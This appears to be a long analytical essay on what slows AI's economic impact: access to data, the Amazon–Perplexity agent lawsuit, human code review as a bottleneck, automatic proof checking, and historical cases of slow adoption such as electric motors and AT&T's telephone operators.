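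The June report, Anthropic (2026), linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. When estimating the share of their tasks that AI could do, people with at least 15 years of work experience gave figures about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said it lacked the judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations that the work required. The respondents were all regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so they don't represent workers in general. Experienced people may also overrate how much their work depends on experience.

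However, experienced and inexperienced workers predicted about the same increase in what AI could do over the next year. This fits the explanation that missing information holds AI back today, but that better models and better records both reduce the problem. None of the reports separates the effect of better models from the effect of better records. An experiment could do so by giving the same model the same business task twice, once with the company's ordinary files and once with a full briefing from the people who do the job.

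### Access refused on purpose

Sometimes the data are in good order but their owner refuses access. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders with the customer's permission. Amazon objects to this and sued Perplexity in November 2025. The case has become an important test of whether a business can exclude an agent that acts for its customers.

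In a letter before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It accused Perplexity of hiding the agent's identity and said this made security risks harder to manage. It also said Comet gave shoppers worse service, for example by not letting them combine a new purchase with a delivery they had already arranged.

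Perplexity said Amazon wanted to protect its advertising income, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the adverts, Shepparton News reported. Amazon also has competing products. According to PPC Land, it has launched a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and tested "Buy For Me", which buys goods from other companies' websites. Amazon's security complaint and Perplexity's explanation could both be true, but they call for different remedies. An agent that identified itself and handled passwords safely would answer the first, but Amazon would still lose the chance to show adverts to the shopper.

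In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of Amazon accounts while Amazon's lawsuit continued. Courthouse News reported that the judge found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with users' permission but without Amazon's, and thought Amazon would probably win under federal and California anti-hacking laws.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site.

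The roundabout method of reading the screen therefore helped Perplexity in court. Cooley warns that developers face a greater risk if their own servers contact a website directly, so that faster and simpler design may be the riskier one, at least under these laws. The court also left open whether an agent with more autonomy could make its developer liable.

The ruling does not give agents a right to shop anywhere. It concerned a temporary order, so the case is still undecided. It also covered only the anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service. The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), which quotes the court's view that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

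Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the technology reporter Ana Maria Constantin (2026) describes a second dispute from the same period. Amazon had asked Meta to stop its new AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on Amazon. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant couldn't see passwords. By 24 September, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) had reported plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

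Amazon didn't need a judge's permission to block Muse. The August decision means Perplexity was probably not breaking anti-hacking laws, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve an agent it can detect. A more capable agent might pass for a human shopper more easily, but hiding would strengthen Amazon's complaint that agents don't operate openly. If Amazon wins its terms-of-service claim, the developer could owe damages even if the agent's disguise were perfect.

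The refusal may not last. Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible AI agent partners. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms can settle on common rules, how much demand there is for shopping agents, and who would pay whom. A fee for each sale, for example, could make up for lost advertising revenue.

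### Could companies sell their data?

Payment might also persuade companies to share their internal data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues this about a period after AI has greatly improved its own software. Forethought expects that by then AI will need no more experience than people do to learn a skill. AI companies would still lack examples of how people do most jobs, but they would need far fewer examples for each job than today's training methods require.

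Forethought estimates that recording people at work could be quick if everyone cooperated. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience within four months. A problem that one worker meets every ten years would appear about 30 times in the recordings, so the AI could learn from events that many workers never see.

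Four months is a short time to record some jobs, though. Anthropic found that tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Recordings of accountants from May to August would miss the busiest part of their year, however many accountants took part. Video is also better at showing what experts do than why they do it. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

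Forethought's larger worry is that companies will refuse to let AI developers train on their data. A manufacturer's records may give it an advantage over its competitors, and if an AI developer trains a general model on them, those competitors can buy the same knowledge. Suppliers of business AI now promise never to train on their customers' data, which is a strong selling point. A company can therefore let an agent use its records for a task without letting the supplier learn from them, but then the knowledge doesn't spread to other companies.

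One solution is for the company to sell its advantage at a high price. Suppose a maker of industrial pumps expects future profits worth $100 million, and an AI company could earn $1 billion by training on the pump maker's records and selling the resulting skills to many industries. Any price between those two figures would leave both better off. Forethought suggests that the AI company could pay with its own shares. It also argues that such deals are rare today because current AI creates a much smaller gain to divide. That is plausible, but if it is true, the lack of deals today is weak evidence for or against the argument.

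The price would depend heavily on how similar the companies' data are. If any one of ten pump makers could supply what the AI company needs, each has a reason to sell before the others, which would push the price down. If the AI company needs the records of all ten, each can hold out for most of the $1 billion, and their demands may add up to more than the deal is worth. Forethought accepts that executives may hold out, or refuse because they want to keep running their own businesses.

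The buyer also has to check that the data are good before paying for them, which requires some of the access it is trying to buy. Even a first look can be expensive, as with the $1 million secure room in Constantin's essay.

Forethought finds another kind of deal more convincing, in which an AI company would train a model on one company's data and let only that company use it. The pump maker would keep its advantage, but much of its expertise would be in an AI system as well as in its employees. The model would learn more slowly than if the AI company combined records from many manufacturers.

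Such an arrangement could still fail. The pump maker may not trust the AI company to keep the model separate, its employees may resist training their replacement, and its managers may be slow to adopt new technology. Laws may also delay some uses of customer data. Forethought doubts that this will be a serious obstacle, but it seems to underestimate the problem for health records. A hospital can't sell patients' records simply because someone offers a high price, and some European research projects waited many months for approval to use health records, sometimes without receiving an answer.

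An exclusive model also still requires much of Constantin's integration work. Someone must obtain, digitise and clean each company's records separately. Very capable AI could do most of the technical part, but it could do less about a manager who keeps cancelling meetings, unless executives decide the gain is worth a fight.

Forethought expects competition to force that decision. Once one company in an industry has automated its work, the others will find it hard to hold out. Forethought guesses that where companies compete, AI will be able to do most of the work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. This forecast depends heavily on competition. Amazon has rivals, but it evidently expects to keep its customers while refusing their agents. A tax office has no rivals, so it could refuse for years without losing taxpayers.

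## Is human checking now the slowest part of AI work?

Suppose a software company's agents produce 50 code changes a day, but its engineers can check only 10. The company finishes 10 changes a day, and the backlog grows by 40 a day. After 20 working days, 800 changes are waiting, and a new one would wait 80 working days for review. If the agents became twice as fast, the company would still finish 10 changes a day, and the backlog would grow by 90 a day.

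Delays start even before agents outpace reviewers, because work arrives unevenly. In a simple queue model, changes arrive at random moments and reviews vary randomly in length. If an average of a changes arrive per day and reviewers can handle c per day, the average change takes 1/(c − a) days to get through review. With 8 arrivals a day and a capacity of 10, the average change takes half a day. If AI raises arrivals by 23%, to 9.84 a day, the average rises to just over six days. Real reviewers would probably start to rush before delays got that long.

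Most of the evidence on checking comes from software companies. Programmers adopted agents early, and their tools record when someone writes, reviews and releases each change.

### More code but little more finished software

At most software companies, a programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined how this process changes when a company adopts AI. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, and cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code submissions, tasks in project-tracking software and calendar meetings, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first line of code to the finished feature.

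Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted AI at different times. Comparing each firm only with its own past would be misleading, because a growing firm writes more code anyway. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March, and its code output rises from 100 to 140 by the summer. Another firm waits until the autumn, and its output rises from 100 to 110 over the same months. The second firm's growth suggests that the first firm's output would have risen by 10 without agents, so the estimated effect is 30. The study combines many such comparisons.

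The method works only if early adopters would have followed the same path as other firms without the tool. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because firms need security checks, legal approval and trial runs before they can use a new tool, and the time people take to complete these steps probably has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The estimate would still be too high if ambitious firms both rushed their approvals and grew faster.

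AI assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 9%. Their effects on other measures were too small to distinguish from chance. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting the tasks that firms marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use, and the larger projects they completed. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Agents might have let engineers take on bigger tasks, which a simple count would miss, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that tasks had become longer. They also found no significant cut in staff,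 although their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to exclude a fall of up to 13.8%.

The extra code seems to have been held up at review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is worse than the queue at the start of this section, where reviewers could always check 10 changes a day. If each change also needs more correction, reviewers can check fewer a day while more arrive.

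Agents could still have raised output. A 12% rise, about half the rise in pull requests, would still fit the study's data. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm that bought the tools, including engineers who ignored them, and the data end in March 2026, before several stronger models came out. On the other hand, the review problem became easier to see as the study grew. When Jellyfish described a preliminary version covering 500 companies, it said code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

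In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that large gains in coding only partly carried over to released software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means neither easily replaces the other. If the two had equal weight in a constant-elasticity (CES) production function and human effort stayed fixed, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. Across four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Faster code review wouldn't increase use, because people have limited time for apps.

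Other industry reports point the same way. Dubach's *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved* cites 2025 figures from Faros AI, another company that measures engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger, which together would mean about five times as much code to review. Review time rose by 91%, while completed tasks rose by 21%. These teams may also have differed from others in ways besides their use of AI. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in June 2026 that checking, code review and security slowed her team, while writing code rarely did any more.

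### What happened at Anthropic?

Anthropic uses its own agents so heavily that its workforce may show early what other companies will face. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research department the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. The calculation counts each agent's hours separately, even when agents work at the same time, and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week.

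Commits per engineer at Anthropic had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. This probably overstates the growth in useful work, since a commit can be a tiny change and agents may commit more often than people do. But Anthropic also closed more deals per salesperson and processed more contracts.

The company tripled in size within a year and its revenue rose sharply, so some of these gains might have come without AI. To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not. Engineers counted as adopters from the first month in which they had at least five agent sessions. Adopters then wrote much more code. But engineers chose when to start, and someone about to begin a large coding project has a good reason to try an agent that month. The study covers one company, which hasn't released the raw data.

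The finding that people cause 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions may exaggerate how much time could be saved. It implies that sessions would take a fifth as long if agents never had to wait. PyTorchKR explains that the study's count of agent hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If the 80% figure includes such waits, an agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. adds fifteen hours of waiting, most of it while the employee is at home. Even during the day, someone who runs five agents will often keep four waiting while reading the work of the fifth.

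The amount of text agents produce is a better sign that attention is scarce. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the output. Much of it probably doesn't need a reader, but engineers can't inspect everything, so they have to rely on tests, summaries, samples or other agents.

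Agents are also bad at telling people which of their requests matter. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they do with a bleeding finger.

Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents. The share of sessions spent on this rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. These estimates come from an AI classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats and counted tasks such as writing instructions for agents, reviewing plans meant for other agents and building dashboards to monitor them. Some of this work comes with using agents, but some is an attempt to remove the bottleneck. For example, employees have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and have had one agent review another's work.

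Coordination between people takes more time too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains part of the increase, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

### Are people checking less?

There is also evidence that each piece of agent work needs less supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, found that among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An earlier internal Anthropic study found that the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months.

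Outside the company, the change was mostly limited to unusually long runs. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted under 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, then got somewhat shorter. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds.

New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble, which takes less time when most actions are fine.

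Run lengths grew steadily rather than jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers that growing trust explains part of the trend, and that people could already give agents more freedom than they do. The inference is reasonable but hard to quantify. METR estimated that one of the models could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest runs lasted about 42 minutes. But an agent may finish such a task much faster than a person would.

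Anthropic also classified why Claude Code stopped. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about an unclear request. It needed a password or other access in 12% of cases and approval for an action in 11%. A model that guessed users' preferences better could avoid many questions about approach, but it would still need passwords and other access. In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reported that, across about 400,000 sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

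People can have more to do even when each session needs fewer interventions. If an engineer's average falls from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, but they run three sessions instead of one, the total rises from 5.4 to 9.9. This could explain how agents became more independent at Anthropic while human attention became scarcer.

*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes how one developer's agents built 11 features for an iPhone app in a 14.6-hour overnight run with no person involved. One agent acted as manager and approved the plans. For each feature, another agent wrote the code, ran tests and recorded the screen as proof that the feature worked. Two AI reviewers, built on models from different companies, then checked the change.

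The model was active only 26% of the time, even though nobody was there to hold up the work. According to the log, the rest went to tests, builds of the app, checks in a simulated phone, other software tools and idle periods. An infinitely fast model would have saved about a quarter of the night. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. Technical waits like these may therefore be easier to shorten than waits for a colleague's attention, although one developer's app is an easy test. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a solo developer with no users faces different problems from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

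Companies with many users have mostly added AI reviewers alongside human ones. Jellyfish gave 18 of its engineers Bugbot, an AI code reviewer, and they then merged more than twice as many pull requests. Jellyfish also reports 39% fewer requests for changes and 20% fewer bugs per developer, and says output was still about double nine months later. But the engineers had submitted their code in pieces 82% smaller than those of colleagues who didn't use the tool, and hadn't written more of it. Small changes are easier to review with or without AI, so the doubling is weak evidence that the engineers finished more software. Jellyfish also sells tools for measuring this kind of improvement, and it presents AI review as helping human reviewers rather than replacing them.

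Wilmers and colleagues offer better evidence on the quality of agents' code. They compared code written by agents and by hand that the same person committed in the same month to the same part of the company's software. Engineers were no more likely to delete or undo the agents' code later. Chen and Stratton did find extra revisions, but they looked at code during review, while the deletions happened afterwards. Both results make sense if reviewers catch the extra faults. In that case, the deletion rate partly reflects human review and doesn't show that companies could do without it. A company could test whether it still needs human review by releasing a random selection of low-risk changes after AI review alone and counting the faults.

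Adding an AI reviewer removes the bottleneck only if it can settle most changes without a person. If agents produce 50 changes a day and engineers can check 10, the reviewer would have to settle at least 80% of them. If the agents produced 500 a day, the reviewer would have to settle at least 98%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that researchers expect AI to address these later bottlenecks as it improves. For that to happen, the share of work that needs a person must fall faster than the amount of work grows.

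### When software can check the answer

How quickly that share can fall depends largely on whether software can distinguish good work from bad, as it often can in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The next day, the proof was available in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October and described its approach that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

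A human referee has to follow each step of a proof and fill in whatever its author left out. A Lean proof has to spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel uses fixed logical rules to check that each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same test whether a famous mathematician or an unknown AI system wrote the proof, so nobody needs to trust the author.

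Proof-checking software has existed for decades, but people used to need years to translate a difficult proof into a form it could read. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years of work, a panel of referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to write a machine-checkable version, which took until 2014. For the local smoothing conjecture, AI did the same kind of translation in about a day.

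People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can reuse them for later attempts, so this part of the checking doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

A reliable checker speeds up the search for answers as well. An AI system can try thousands of ideas, discard those that fail and show people only the one that passes. If a referee had to read every attempt, the search could go no faster than the referee could read.

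Ordinary software tests offer a weaker version of the same advantage. An agent can find out at once that its change has broken the payment page, but only if someone wrote a test for that page. Programmers can also prove that a program always behaves as specified, but this requires an exact specification of what it should do, and in many companies nobody has written one.

### Work without a reliable test

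In the vaccine example, software can confirm that the agent's program runs and that its totals add up, but not that the agent was right to leave out patients who moved away during the study. If people with side effects were more likely to move, perhaps to live near relatives, the vaccine would look safer than it is. An epidemiologist has to judge whether that is plausible.

Liang's "novelty bottleneck" model allows for this difference between kinds of work. It uses two numbers between 0 and 1. Novelty, n, is the share of decisions where the agent can't predict what the person wants. Verifiability, v, is how far software can check the result. In one version, the human effort per decision is:

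n(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

The formula counts the effort of specifying one decision as 1. The 0.8 means that, with a perfect automatic test, the agent can resolve 80% of the unpredictable decisions by retrying until its work passes. The second term is the effort of inspecting the result by hand, and the 0.02 covers coordination. The table applies the formula to routine work, with a novelty of 0.1, and to novel work, with a novelty of 0.8.

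| Kind of work | Software can fully check the result | Only a person can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.04 (fixing a simple bug) | 0.17 (writing a standard report) |
| Novel | 0.18 (designing an algorithm with a full set of tests) | 0.87 (planning a product strategy) |

With the values Liang chose for illustration, an automatic test cuts human effort to about a quarter or a fifth of what it would otherwise be, so novel work with a test needs about as much human effort as routine work without one. The exact ratios mean little, but the pattern could explain why AI can prove a conjecture that had been open for 35 years while companies still have a person read the routine reports it writes.

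Without a test, small errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a person has to check its work every 22 steps to keep the chance of a mistake between check-ins to about 20%. Liang argues that better agents reduce the need for check-ins only slowly, because each extra "nine" of reliability, such as the move from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much engineering effort as the last. But by Liang's own formula, a 99.9% reliable agent needs a check-in only every 223 steps. Each extra nine cuts the number of check-ins about tenfold, which seems a good return on the effort.

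Companies could hire more reviewers to handle the remaining check-ins. In Liang's model, a team of the best size can finish a job four times as large in twice the time because its members work in parallel, but the total human effort still quadruples.

Liang also assumes that meaningful checking requires a person to inspect at least a fixed share of the output. That is too strict for work made up of many similar items. If an accountant picks 300 invoices at random and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole batch are wrong, whether the batch contains 10,000 or 10 million. Sampling helps much less with a computer program or a drug trial plan, where one rare mistake can ruin the whole program or trial.

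Agents that learn during a job could save even more human effort. Liang considers an agent whose chance of needing guidance on its nth decision is 1/n, which is one in two on the second decision and one in a hundred on the hundredth. It would ask about seven questions over 1,000 decisions and about fourteen over a million, so human effort would hardly grow with the size of the job. Liang thinks current agents fall short of this because they can take in new information during a task but don't update their underlying model.

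An AI reviewer could also learn to make judgements that now need a person, but companies would find it harder to know when to trust it. A software company can compare an AI reviewer's verdicts with the bugs that appear over the following months, but a company that asks AI to review its product strategy may wait years to see how the strategy does, and will never see how the rejected one would have done. In the meantime, it can only compare the AI's verdict with its managers' opinions, which may also be wrong.

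## How fast do organisations replace manual processes?

Factories took about forty years to get the main benefits of electric motors. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, took nearly ninety years to replace its operators with machines. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite these histories because in both cases the machines worked long before the organisations were ready for them. The delays had different causes, though, and only part of each seems likely to apply to AI.

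### Electric motors in factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and didn't supply half until around 1920.

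In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft below the ceiling, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The machines had to stand near the shaft, so owners often stacked workshops on several floors to keep everything close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but didn't change how the work was done.

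The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts driving the machines, a factory could be a cheap single-storey building, with the machines arranged in the order the product passed through them. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. US manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David links roughly half the acceleration to electric motors.

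Waiting to electrify was often sensible, because an old factory could still make money and the new layout usually needed a new building. Industries that were building new factories anyway electrified first.

A company that adds AI to an existing process may gain as little as a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old drive shaft. But an office process should be cheaper to rebuild than a factory, because much of it consists of software, forms and habits, and AI can at least rewrite the software and forms.

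### Telephone operators at AT&T

Telephone operators connected callers by plugging cables into a switchboard. By March 1889, an inventor had designed a machine to do this. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to use it. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, on 4 June 1978.

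The usual explanations for slow adoption don't fit AT&T, which was rich, made its own equipment and was already testing automatic switches in the 1900s. It also had a strong reason to use them: the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of customers. An exchange with 100 customers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. By the 1920s, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its staff were operators.

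AT&T could not easily remove its operators because nearly everything else it did depended on them. It had designed its equipment, prices, billing and customer service around them. Before it could remove them, it needed dial telephones, customers who knew how to use them and another way to record billable calls. Feigenbaum and Gross call a task that interacts with all the others an "integral task".

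When a company automates a task, adapting the activities linked to it can cost more than the automation saves. Suppose automating a task would save $10 million and adapting each linked activity would cost $1 million. The company would gain $7 million if the task had three linked activities but lose $2 million if it had twelve, even though the machine works equally well in both cases.

Once AT&T had adapted its switches and its business to each other, it automated fairly quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that the company mechanised over half of the US telephone network between 1920 and 1940. The rest took until 1978, mainly because automatic switching was more worthwhile in large exchanges than in small ones. An operator could easily handle the few possible connections in a village, so AT&T waited until the equipment improved or the village grew.

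AT&T took about thirty years to start automating its telephone network, twenty years to convert the first half and almost forty years to convert the rest. Only the first thirty years were mainly organisational delay. The slow final stage might not recur with AI, because software costs little to copy and a small firm can use the same model as a large one. It could recur if every firm also needs expensive data integration, which small firms are less able to afford.

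Many inventions need no reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross note that farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, and that doctors adopted antibiotics without much change to how they practised. A robot that scans supermarket shelves for missing goods is similarly easy to add. A robot waiter is harder to add because it has to coordinate with the kitchen and customers as it takes orders, clears tables and brings the bill. Some uses of AI, such as software that flags suspicious card payments, resemble the shelf scanner. An agent that handles insurance claims from start to finish is closer to the waiter.

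### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new ability has to pass through four stages before it changes much, and each stage has its own speed limit. The table follows the slides of Narayanan's talk of the same name.

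| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the abilities into products | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses need safety checks |
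| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Reorganisation and legal change are slow |

The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a chess program that surpassed every human player within hours by playing against itself. Waymo's cars took about twenty years of work, much of it on real roads, because some of their faults appeared only there. Similarly, a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

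Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, distinguishes the time people need to learn a tool from the time institutions need to change. People learn slowly but fairly predictably. Institutional change is harder to forecast because many parties have to agree to it. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

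Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even AI that improves itself would face these limits, since improving its design doesn't change laws or reorganise hospitals. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This is consistent, but it means that the argument has to be settled by evidence of how quickly organisations change when better AI is available to them, rather than by test scores.

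The sequel, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, appeared in November 2026, after AI had improved greatly. In it, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. In the earlier follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself.

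They have therefore kept their forecast about the economy despite a large change in their view of the technology. That is reasonable if the limits lie outside the AI, but it would be a mistake if AI eventually becomes able to do the reorganising.

### AI that joins like an employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this point would come with the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a company could hire like a remote employee. It would have a login and a company computer, read shared files, join meetings, ask colleagues questions and work on a project for weeks.

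Aschenbrenner accepted that weaker AI takes a lot of work to integrate, because companies have to build connectors, rewrite their procedures and train their staff. But an AI that can work like a remote employee can use the systems a company has already built for people. He expected this kind of AI to arrive before most companies had finished adapting to the weaker systems, so its economic effect might come as a sudden jump.

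*Lab vs. Life* argues that AI might adapt itself to the job, while earlier technologies required companies to adapt the job to the machine. The telephone exchange illustrates the difference. The 1889 machine could do only one part of an operator's job, so AT&T had to change everything that depended on the other parts. A robot able to sit at the switchboard, plug in cables, talk to callers and write down the charges would have needed no new telephones or billing system, so AT&T could have replaced its operators one at a time.

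But the switchboard would still have been there. Connections in large cities would have been just as tangled, and AT&T would have needed more and more robots. The robots would have been like the electric motor attached to the old shaft. An AI remote worker could make adoption much faster, but most of the gains could still come later, when the company redesigns the work. It could also help with the redesign, which neither a motor nor a telephone switch could do.

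In a December 2025 essay, the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for AI that was not yet good enough. He argued that if AI systems were like people on a server, they would spread faster than human hires do, and companies hire people all the time. A new employee needs months to learn the job, while an AI system could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. Hiring is also risky because an employer can't be sure how good a candidate is, whereas a company that already has one good AI worker can run another copy.

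*Lab vs. Life* cites Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of an AI equivalent of its best engineers, with their judgement and tacit knowledge. Such copying could matter a great deal, because a human expert has to spend time training each apprentice and some of the skill is lost.

Patel's comparison is strongest for a company that already wants to fill a post, because the post comes with a manager, a budget and a list of duties. A company that takes on 1,000 AI workers has no such posts for them, so someone must decide what they should work on and who is responsible if one of them sends a customer the wrong contract. Companies that grow very fast by hiring people face the same problem.

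Patel's claim was also conditional. He used it to argue that the models of 2025 lacked important abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job, so he too expected them to have a limited effect. He and Narayanan would disagree about whether a better model would lead a company to start using an AI subscription it had left unused.

### Can AI learn from outcomes alone?

Even an AI remote worker would have to learn how its company works. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton business school, asked in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025) whether that is necessary.

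The "garbage can" theory of organisations, from 1972, holds that problems, solutions and decision-makers come together more or less by chance, so a company's processes are largely accidents that nobody planned or wrote down. If AI has to understand these processes before it can help, companies face years of mapping their own procedures. The "bitter lesson", described by the computer scientist Rich Sutton in 2019, is that AI systems that learn by using a lot of computing power tend to beat systems with human knowledge built in. For example, chess programs improved most when programmers stopped trying to teach them how grandmasters think.

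The bitter lesson, applied to a company, suggests that managers should define what a good result looks like and train AI to produce it by any method. Suppose an employee spends two days a month on a sales report, emailing the regional offices, converting currencies and correcting the mistakes that one office always makes. An AI system trained on sales records and on managers' ratings of finished reports could learn to write a good report without any data on the steps she follows.

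An employee who writes a report on orders may also phone the warehouse when one looks unusually large. An AI trained on her reports would not learn to make that call, because the reports don't mention it, and the warehouse would start to run out of stock. Telephone operators had a similar second task when they recorded charges while connecting calls. Training on outcomes works only if the company can list all the outcomes it cares about.

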